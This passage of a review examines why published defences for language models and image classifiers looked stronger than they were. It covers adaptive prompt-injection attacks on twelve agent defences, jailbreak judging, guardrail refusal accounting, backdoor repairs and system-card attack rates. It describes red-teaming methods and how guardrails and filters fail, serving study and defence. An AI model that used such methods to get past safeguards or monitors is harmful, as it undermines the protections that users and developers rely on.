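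| Meta-SecAlign | AgentDojo | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | AgentDojo | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | AgentDojo | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | AgentDojo | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInject | Almost no attacks missed | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | AgentDojo | 0% | 89% |

The fixed-attack figures for StruQ and Data Sentinel come from their designers, while those for the defences tested on AgentDojo come from the re-test, which used the benchmark's standard attack. The team's tables include no fixed-attack figures for the two jailbreak defences. Five of the defences failed against the standard attack in 15% to 28% of scenarios, so adaptive attacks don't explain the whole gap between their designers' claims and the new results. Fixed attacks against Spotlighting succeeded only 1% of the time on Meta-SecAlign and 0% on GPT-5 Mini,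 but those two models resisted nearly all the fixed attacks even without Spotlighting.

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they used different benchmarks and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. RPO's 98% is a share of harmful requests, Spotlighting's 99% is a share of agent scenarios, and Data Sentinel's figure is the model's accuracy on a task the attacker had substituted for the user's.

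The result also depends on the model behind the defence. The last column below shows how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 73% |
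| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, no attack success rate exceeded 81%, though the team expected a larger attack budget to raise the rates. They concluded that prompting defences add no robustness, but Spotlighting cut the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That is a large difference for a sample of 80 scenarios, although the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

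The fixed attack used one prepared message per scenario, while the search could try hundreds, so some of the increase from 0% to 71% may come from repetition alone. Sending the fixed attack 800 times would have shown how much. The same mismatch made Generation Exploitation look so much better than GCG. Real attackers can also retry, so the mismatch doesn't support a claim that a defence stops them. The first row of the table gives a fair comparison, because the search had the same budget against the undefended model.

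### Why fixed test sets misled

A static test set contains attacks written before the defence existed. If a designer trains the defence on similar examples, it may learn to recognise their wording instead of the attacker's aim. Public test sets are also small, which makes this overfitting more likely. In most of machine learning, an overfitted model is still useful on familiar cases, but an attacker can choose unfamiliar ones.

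*AgentDojo* (2024) had warned about this, describing itself as "not meant to be a static benchmark with fixed attacks" because it is very easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack. Researchers were supposed to add their own attacks, but many used only the ones supplied.

A fixed attack can also be too weak to test a defence. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A designer who used only that model and attack would report a 0% attack success rate for any defence, including one that did nothing.

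An adaptive attack can still be weak. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Meta-SecAlign built on the model Qwen3.6-27B. A set of fixed attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time, a basic adaptive attack 5.5%, and PISmith, which trains an attacker model against each target, 94.0%. The basic adaptive attack therefore understated the model's vulnerability even more than the fixed attacks did.

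Weaker adaptive tests of the same defences have given much lower attack success rates than Nasr and colleagues reported. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the average success rate across several defences on one small model rose from 21.7% under the best fixed attack to 41.8% under the best adaptive one. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50% of the time.

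### Five hundred people against an automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for the agent to read and watched its reasoning and actions. They did not know which defences, if any, were in use.

The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defence. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

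This comparison favours the people, because it counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it. Up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, while the search had one run with no restarts. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the contest is good evidence that a large group finds weaknesses that one automated run misses, but weak evidence that a typical person attacks better than the search.

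The success rate per submission ranged from 0.0% to 43.7% across the published challenges, and it was sometimes higher with a defence than without one. In a Spotlighting challenge on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with the defence and 28.8% without it. This doesn't show that Spotlighting helps attackers, because people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter attacks, which scored higher, and the mix of participants could differ between challenges.

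### When raising the cost is enough

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. They also gave their attackers detailed feedback. Against the filters, the search received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, and the reinforcement-learning attacker could read the description of each defence in its paper. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, knowing how the defence worked raised the search's success rate from 76% to 95%.

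A real attacker who plants text on a web page may get much less feedback and far fewer tries. A defence that an expert can break with enough effort may still stop most attacks, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their figures show that some defences increased the number of queries an attack needed. The median before the first success was 14 on Llama 3.3 70B and 37 on Meta-SecAlign, and PIGuard raised it from 13 to 46 on Gemini. These medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the effect. But 37 or 46 automated queries still take little effort, and an attacker who can rehearse on their own copy of the system might not need many tries against the victim.

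The attacker's budget still affects success rates on the newest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the models it tested. Attacks against it succeeded 13% of the time with 150 queries and 34% with the full budget.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, object that the 2025 attacks often involved a person, so other researchers can't easily repeat them or apply them to many defences. Their automated attacker has a small budget and receives only its text's success rate as feedback. On an agent using GPT-4o mini, it raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28%. The 2025 study reached a much higher 71% with a different model and a better-informed attacker, but 28% is enough to show that PIGuard's perfect score against fixed attacks was a misleading measure of its resistance to even a modest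 attacker.

### How the designers responded

Some designers of these defences already knew the problem well. David Wagner, who wrote the 2016 and 2017 attack papers with Carlini, helped design both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin, who also helped design StruQ, was a main author of the re-test that broke it.

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) reported that attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo. In the current version of the paper, they cite the re-test and accept that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". They also report that their own gradient attack succeeded 47.1% of the time on another benchmark.

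Two of the designers, Chen and Wagner, then worked on SecOPD with Peng and Lian. Meta-SecAlign learns from whole responses, marked as good or bad. SecOPD instead scores each token by how probable it would be if the injected text were absent, so the model can learn which part of a mixed response was wrong. Peng and colleagues trained a new PISmith attacker against each defended model and gave it ten tries at each of 1,024 examples:

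| Defence on Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed attacks | PISmith | Average score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on whole responses | 15.0% | 61.2% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 88.1% |

Peng and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that "you cannot rely on the model to be secure". The attack they used is a much better test than a fixed list, and it broke the earlier defence almost completely. But they count an attack as successful only if two judge models, each asked three times, agree every time, so they may miss some real successes. They also say that stronger attacks may break SecOPD.

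The 9.0% could also partly reflect a poor search. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a different defence, also tried PISmith. For most combinations of model and defence, the attacker never received any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers wrote that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claimed protection only against fixed attacks, though they could have reported a success rate of zero.

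Some designers now attack their own work before publishing. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reported that one detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none when the attacker knew how it worked. A second detector caught none of 20 attacks adapted to it, though several detectors together caught all 20. However, attacks adapted to only one detector are a weak test of the whole set. When Nasr and colleagues combined several filters, their attacks still succeeded.

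### Restricting what an agent may do

Other defences limit what the model can do if an attacker fools it. Progent checks every action against a list of rules. CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text and tracks where each piece of data came from. In its designers' test, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, and no injection of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. An undefended agent completed 84%.

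Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the plan in advance, because in most of their scenarios the injected text could not affect the plan and the attack was certain to fail. They also noted that such defences suit only some tasks. The twelve failures therefore don't show that this kind of defence fails. Nor can they be used to estimate a failure rate for language-model defences in general, because the team chose the twelve to cover a range of techniques.

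Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that designers had tested defences of this kind mostly on fixed attacks, just as they had tested the defences that later failed. The researchers tested Progent on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their attack targeted the part of Progent that writes and updates the rules, which is the only part that uses a language model. The table gives averages over three runs.

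| AgentDojo setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood attack, but the adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, which the 2020 re-tests of image defences showed is a sign of a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that making their attack look harmless to the rule-writer made it less persuasive to the agent. The workspace results don't show whether Progent works, because the attack failed there even without a defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

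The tests by Ma and colleagues are stronger evidence for Progent, because the same attacker succeeded against other defences. Five of the ten defences they tested had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on GPT-4o mini, and their adaptive attacker got past all of these except Progent. However, the attacker had a small budget and no information about which defence it faced.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a narrower setting. An AI attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that leaked no secrets, in 15,000 attacks, was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it. But a program can check for a few known secrets much more easily than it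 can decide whether an agent should send a particular email.

Rules work best when the user says exactly what they want. If the request is "read this email and do what it asks", the action has to depend on the untrusted text, so no rule can simply exclude that text. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often on requests of this kind. Restricting actions also doesn't stop an injection that only makes the agent write a misleading summary.

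### Refusals credited to a guardrail

A guardrail is a filter that sits in front of a model and blocks harmful requests. The model can also refuse by itself, and a published success rate combines the two. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated them. When the guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so each refusal has only one source. The guardrail's share is

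$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{guardrail blocks}}{\text{guardrail blocks} + \text{model refusals}}$$

They tested one text-only guardrail on two models, with 100 harmful requests in each setting:

| What the guardrail could read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
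| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last setting can't occur in real use, because an attacker sends only the disguised request, not the plain one stored in the benchmark. When the test code gave the guardrail the plain request, attack success fell from 25–48% to 1%. Both tests would have the same description in an ordinary results table.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the code that researchers share. The reference implementation has one field for the prompt, so it cannot separate what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. Four other published test programs have the same gap. A researcher who copies the code can therefore inflate a defence's score without noticing. The largest measured benefit of another defence, ECSO, fell from 63 percentage points to 3 when the defence could read only what an attacker would send.

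The share measures whether refusals came from the guardrail or the model. It doesn't measure how much harm the guardrail prevented, since the model might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway. But it can reveal a guardrail that does nothing. When 100 requests were presented as images, a text-only guardrail blocked none of them, and the model behind it refused 91. A guardrail that could read images blocked 99, and the model refused the remaining one. The totals of 91 and 100 are similar, but a company that moved the text-only guardrail to a model with weaker safety training would lose nearly all of that protection.

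## What the cases share and which reporting rules helped

In all nine cases, the mistake made a proposed method look better than it was. A weak attack makes a defence look strong, while a lenient judge or hundreds of tries make a jailbreak look strong. People tend to check a disappointing result more carefully than a pleasing one, so these mistakes can happen without dishonesty. Critics also made mistakes in their own favour. Carlini attacked a faulty copy of stochastic activation pruning, and the first re-test of "Ensemble everything everywhere" exceeded the perturbation limit.

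The table shows the main fault in each case.

| Case | First result | What counted as success | What the re-test changed | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Attack success cut from 95.89% to 0.45% | A chosen wrong label, with at most 112 pixels changed | 96.4% with a repaired attack | Weak attack |
| Nine ICLR 2018 defences | Robustness to white-box attackers | Mostly a wrong label within a fixed limit | Six failed completely and one partly | Weak attack |
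| Thirteen defences re-tested in 2020 | Robustness, usually even to adaptive attacks | Mostly a wrong label within a fixed limit | All were much weaker than claimed | Weak attack |
| 49 models under AutoAttack | Published robust accuracies | A wrong label within a fixed limit | Lower for 48 models, by over 10 points for 13 | Weak attack |
| Four poisoning attacks | 69% to 92% success in recreated set-ups | The attacker's label on the target, over 100 trials | 1% to 51% with ordinary data augmentation | Unrepresentative set-up |
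| Five backdoor repairs | Attack success cut to 3% or less | The attacker's label on a triggered image | 84% to 98% after brief retraining | Changed definition |
| Eight jailbreaks under three judges | Translation succeeds on 96.0% of requests | No refusal phrase in the response | 2.7% when the judge required useful help | Changed definition |
| Generation Exploitation and GCG | 89% against 31% | One success from 392 responses, or from one | No valid ranking; 50 plain requests reached 83% | Changed definition |
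| Twelve language-model defences | Attack success near zero for most | The attacker's goal reached in a scenario or request | Above 90% for most | Weak attack |

### What a stronger attack can't fix

In five of the cases, the main fault was a weak attack. A stronger attack was the right fix because it brought the measured result closer to the true value.

A stronger attack doesn't make success rates comparable when they are defined differently. If someone improved GCG until its single response succeeded on 60% of requests, comparing that 60% with the rate of an attack allowed 392 responses per request would still be meaningless. Giving both attacks the same number of tries and the same judge would fix this, and it requires no new attack methods.

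An unrepresentative set-up needs a different remedy. Researchers have to vary the conditions and report the results for each. A stronger poisoning attack on models trained without data augmentation might have raised the 92%, but it would have shown little about models trained in the usual way.

Some cases combine these faults. In the 2025 re-test of language-model defences, the adaptive attacks were stronger but also had many more tries. The backdoor repairs stopped the original trigger from working on the model as repaired, but they failed when other researchers tested the larger claim that the backdoor was gone.

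### Threat models and the 2019 checklist

When a paper states its threat model, critics know which attacks would refute its claim. This helped in the dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere". Because everyone had agreed on the 8/255 limit, Fort could show that the critics had exceeded it. But stating a threat model doesn't improve the designers' own attack, and the attacker it specifies can be too weak. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against an attacker who didn't know about them, solely to show that some failed even then. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the two regretted not making that purpose clear, and discouraged researchers from citing the study to justify such tests.

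"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness", by Carlini and colleagues, is best known for its checklist, which covers errors that can invalidate a result, common pitfalls and checks for special cases. The first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues included each recommendation because it would have exposed a flaw in a real evaluation, but they call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences of the time, such as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, did not satisfy them all.

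Nobody appears to have counted how many papers follow the checklist. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020 give some idea of what it could have caught:

| Check on the 2019 list | What happened in a defence re-tested in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Attack the full defence from end to end | Designers of the Fourier defence attacked the classifier without it |
| With very large changes, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing | Error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% when an attacker could turn any image grey |
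| Doubling the number of steps should not help the attack | Accuracy with ensemble diversity fell from 20% at 50 steps to 10% at 250 |
| Adaptive attacks should do better than any others | Two adaptive attacks on ME-Net did much worse than the main attack |

The table shows that the checklist's advice was sound and took little effort to apply. Designers may not have ignored it, since some of these papers were probably finished before the checklist appeared. No general list would have caught every fault, though. To break asymmetrical adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues had to notice that only the detector for the predicted class could reject an image.

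Several of the checks work poorly for language models. An attack that can change an image without limit should always fool a classifier, so if it fails, the test is broken. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that automated attacks on language models often fail even without a limit, and even against undefended models, so a failure may only mean that the search was poor.

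Trivial attacks are also harder to exclude without a natural limit. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks a model to repeat harmful text included in the prompt. The model then produces harmful text, but the attacker gains nothing.

### Released code and small differences in set-up

Publishing code helps because it lets critics test the real defence and lets others check the critics. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as attacking them. Dhillon and Carlini could find the error in the attack on stochastic activation pruning only because both sides had published their code.

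Other researchers need to be able to run the code that a paper publishes, and AutoAdvExBench found that most of the defences it collected could not be run. Carlini and colleagues had asked designers to release their trained models as well, with a single command that runs the whole defence on one input.

For language models, small choices that papers often leave out can change the result. These include the chat template, which is the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends, and the filter, which removes tokens the attack should not use, such as those a user could not type. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six ways, any of which a careful researcher might have chosen.

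| Chat template | Token filter | Precision of the model's weights | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta | From a popular GCG program | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta | Strict, but non-English characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

Beyer and colleagues report a success rate 14 points lower on the 8-bit model, but they compare it with the first row, which also used a different template. With the same template, the difference is 6 points. A new attack could seem to beat GCG by several points only because its designers used a different template. In another test, on Llama 2, mishandling an invisible space token lowered GCG's success rate by 28%.

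Shared code can spread mistakes as well. Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used implementations of GCG often let through tokens that no user could send. The guardrail code with a single field for the prompt is another example.

### Common benchmarks and the size of test sets

RobustBench is the best example of a reporting rule that worked. Under its fixed rules, the record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44% to 74%, and most of that gain is probably real. However, the rules exclude several kinds of defence, and AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some that they allow.

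Language-model researchers also have common benchmarks but use them less consistently. According to Beyer and colleagues, many still write their own code because the shared programs are inflexible or unreliable, and universities give little credit for maintaining them.

The test sets are also small, typically 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use only a subset. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

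Comparing two attacks requires a larger gap than many readers expect. If each attack has a true success rate of p and researchers test it on its own random set of n requests, the measured rates have to differ by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. With p = 0.5, that is 11 points for 150 requests and 20 points for 50. Using the same requests for both attacks usually reduces the gap needed.

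Testing on a small subset saves computation for the first team but creates more work for later ones. With its usual settings, GCG makes 256,000 forward passes through the target model for every request. To compare fairly with a paper that used an undocumented selection of 50 requests, a researcher has to repeat that computation on a new selection.

Beyer and colleagues also argue for small sets. If one attack succeeds nearly every time and another rarely does, 50 requests are enough to show the difference. A carefully chosen set of 100 questions can also predict a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with over 15,000 questions. These are good arguments for small early experiments, but they don't justify using small sets to measure the differences of five or ten points that many papers report.

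### Adaptive tests and outside attackers

Almost no papers on adversarial-example defences included adaptive tests in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. The practice is less common for backdoor defences, where 58% of papers considered an adaptive attacker. Most of the thirteen defences broken in 2020 had already been through an adaptive test, so having run one is weak evidence that a defence works. A rule requiring adaptive tests works better when designers must also show that their adaptive attack succeeds more often than non-adaptive ones.

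Outsiders have been more effective, making most of the corrections in the nine cases, although some had an interest in the result. Min and colleagues, for example, proposed a backdoor repair of their own. Schwinn and colleagues counted more than 50 defences from leading conferences that adaptive attacks had broken. They doubted that researchers would do the same for language models, because attacks on them cost so much more and many researchers would lack the money or the incentive.

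Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language-model defences in one paper. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so their success doesn't refute the concern about the resources such attacks require.

Contests and bounties, which pay outsiders for successful attacks, can bring in many more people. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, entrants found weaknesses that the automated search had missed. But a contest is better for finding failures than for measuring a defence's strength, because its success rate depends on who enters and how often they try.

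Outside reports also need an agreed definition of success. SecurityWeek described a dispute over jailbreaks that a researcher reported in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. After examining the examples, Anthropic said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. A record of which model produced each response would settle the first point. The second depends on whether a jailbreak has to provide useful help, a point on which HarmBench and StrongREJECT differ.

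### Judge checks and numbers of attempts

Measured success rates still depend on the judge. Beyer and colleagues scored 5,269,564 responses with two popular judges, the HarmBench classifier and a small StrongREJECT model. The success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. An attack that looks stronger under one judge may therefore just produce responses that this judge tends to count as successes.

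Some researchers check their judge against human labels, while others don't say how they scored responses. Beyer and colleagues recommend using more than one judge and having a person read about 100 responses for each new attack or defence.

Reading a random 100 of the responses that a judge flags as successes takes little time and would catch the worst errors. If 80% of the flagged responses are real successes, the sample estimates that share to within about 8 points. This is too imprecise to separate two attacks with similar success rates, but it would have revealed the problem with the translation attack, where at least half of the responses that the trained classifier counted as successes on Vicuna apparently only translated the request.

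Rando and colleagues describe how a designer could build the benchmark's judge into the defence and block every response it labels harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score by definition, even if it let through every harmful response that the judge misses. A second judge can help to reveal this problem.

Beyer and colleagues ask researchers to separate attacks that test one finished prompt from those that test many, and to compare attacks at either a fixed attacker budget or a fixed success rate. Reporting only a final score can make GCG look inefficient, because its default settings use many steps. A curve of success against effort would show that GCG reaches a substantial success rate with far fewer.

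### How OpenAI and Anthropic report their tests

A system card is a document in which a company describes its tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, both published in September 2026, include success rates by number of attempts. Both also include the same outside test, a collection of prompt injections from public contests run by the security company Gray Swan.

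| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Protection during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | General blocking filters, but none specific to prompt injection |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | The same |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | A version with safeguards enabled |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | Not stated |

The first two rows come from Anthropic and the last two from OpenAI. These results are about as comparable as two companies' results get, because the test maker, type of attack and number of attempts are the same. Anthropic's version has 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's has 1,810, but this difference is unlikely to explain the eightfold gap between the two newest models.

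The protection differs more, because when a filter blocked a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in 23% of runs. Anthropic found almost the same success rate per run with the older model (1 of 1,653 runs) as with Fable 5.1 (4 of 5,471), so the switch probably didn't distort the result much.

The choice of attacks can also favour some models. Contestants wrote these attacks against particular models, which tend to do worse on the resulting test. Anthropic therefore leaves such models out of its own results, but OpenAI does not say whether contestants had attacked either of its two models.

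The figures show only that Fable 5.1 resisted this fixed collection of attacks better than GPT-6 Astra did. They don't show how either model would do against an attacker who adapts. Opus 5 scored 4.8% here, but in another Anthropic test, a stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against it.

The companies' other figures are much harder to compare, even when they look alike. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests. Anthropic reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests when working as a coding agent. These two percentages can't be compared because OpenAI's requests were attempts to get around the model's safety training, whereas Anthropic's were 61 prompts that broke its usage policy, each sent ten times.

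Even within one card, the definition of success changes from test to test. OpenAI counts the model as successful in conversations where the attacker adapts over several turns only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. For its own tests of instructions hidden in outside material, OpenAI averages over single queries. Astra's score on these tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so its failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. But if every query had an independent 0.21% chance of failure, an attacker with 100 queries would still succeed about 19% of the time.

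OpenAI also runs a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models do badly on it, as OpenAI says is expected, so Astra's lead over them partly reflects how the set was chosen. To check that Astra had not just learned one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data.

In older cards, the attack success rate varies widely with the number of attempts and the setting. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against that model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6%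 with 200. Added safeguards reduced the last figure to 57.1%.

These figures can't be compared with Fable 5.1's 1.0% to show a trend, because Anthropic has since added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the Gray Swan test. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them, and it warns readers not to compare Astra's scores directly with those in earlier cards. Both companies retest some older models alongside the new one, which gives a fairer comparison over time.

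### Whether the field is making progress

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial machine learning has moved on to problems that are hard even to define, without having solved its earlier, simpler one. In image classification, a researcher could limit pixel changes to 8/255 and count the errors, yet ten years of work did not produce a reliable solution. Carlini and Tramèr, two of the paper's four authors, wrote many of the re-tests and have seen defences fail repeatedly.

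They consider language-model problems harder in three ways:

- **Definition.** Researchers disagree about what counts as harmful, and even older questions have become vague. A membership inference attack, for example, tries to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. But a model can know the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and fan discussions without having trained on the book.
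- **Solution.** Text can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so gradients are less useful for finding attacks. Designers also have little basis for mathematical guarantees, because neither the attacker's goal nor the range of possible attacks has a precise definition.
- **Evaluation.** Companies change their models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat. A proper poisoning experiment also needs a clean model for comparison, and training a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

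A 2025 paper warned that another decade of work might not produce meaningful progress. The version for the 2026 ICML conference has a blunter title, "Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", though its abstract says only that the work *may* be failing.

In 2025, Rando and colleagues pointed out that people still found better attacks on language models than programs did. That point has since become weaker, because by 2026 AI agents were devising attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods. Researchers may soon be able to run strong tests without a team of experts, which would help with weak attacks but wouldn't fix vague definitions.

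Schwinn and colleagues largely accept the diagnosis but think simpler goals could restore progress. They suggest, for example, testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, since a program can detect a slur much more reliably than it can judge harm. They also propose training a model to reveal a secret key only when given a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists and could tell unambiguously whether a given attack had worked. To make results repeatable, Schwinn and colleagues want public leaderboards, more work on small open models, and access to fixed versions of commercial ones.

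Beyer and colleagues focus on reducing noise through larger test sets, documented settings and equal budgets. Their paper shares four authors with that of Schwinn and colleagues, so the two papers do not independently support the same view.

The disagreement with Rando and colleagues is smaller than the titles suggest, because they also recommend well-defined sub-problems for scientific work. They accept work on less well-defined problems when it demonstrates a clear and immediate danger, as long as each paper states whether its purpose is to advance the science or to demonstrate a danger. The two sides still disagree about whether success on a narrow problem would make real systems safer.

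In image classification, a fixed measure let researchers identify which methods worked, and the best score on CIFAR-10 rose by 30 points. But a model trained to resist small pixel changes may still fail when someone changes the colours or adds a sticker. Carlini and colleagues therefore treated resistance to small pixel changes as a minimum requirement, because a model that lacks it will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions.

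Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this gap. People discovered that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could jailbreak most leading models, which automated attacks on standard benchmarks had missed. Researchers who worked only on slurs and secret keys might have missed it too.

Prompt injection may be a good compromise because the task is realistic and success is often clear from the agent's actions. Rando and colleagues agree but note that realistic test environments are expensive to build and that the attacker still has no natural limit.

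### Security without a common score

Rando and colleagues also answer four more optimistic views. One is that the field looks less successful because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. They present this as a possible reading of the same facts. It is a fair one, since results can look worse on harder problems even while the field is making progress, but it doesn't show that the field is making progress.

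Another argument is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a language model should never give instructions for building explosives, whereas an image classifier must label some pictures "cat" and not others. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split such a request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. They also compare newer defences that check the model's internal state for signs of harm with the ten detectors that failed in 2017.

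The third view is that companies don't need a model that never fails, because filters, monitoring and other layers can make failure rare enough. Schwinn and colleagues see some support for this. Filters that read a language model's input and output have performed well, whereas an image classifier produces only a label, which gives a filter no comparable output to check. A company can also ban a user after several failed attacks, and a test that allows unlimited attempts doesn't account for this.

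This argument is convincing for ordinary misuse. A bank can see that its fraud losses are falling without knowing how its controls rank against another bank's. A company could likewise learn from its own records that fewer attacks succeed, or that they cost more, without a score shared across companies.

When an old attack stops working on a commercial model, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model improved or a filter now recognises that one attack. Rando and colleagues warn that layers of secret defences prevent the kind of testing that exposed earlier failures. The company's own records are also incomplete. Anthropic said a review of recent use found no evidence that anyone had got around Fable 5's safeguards to produce truly dangerous content, but such a review can count only the misuse it detects.

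The last view is that newer models are already harder to attack, and the September 2026 results support this for fixed attacks. On the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Each pair comes from one card, so the test was the same for both models.

Rando and colleagues accepted in 2025 that this kind of progress might be real, but they objected that resisting typical attacks is different from resisting the best one, and that most models still produced harmful content under attack. Lower rates on a fixed collection of attacks don't show that a model would resist the best one. The improvement is still useful to a company whose attackers mostly copy published prompts.
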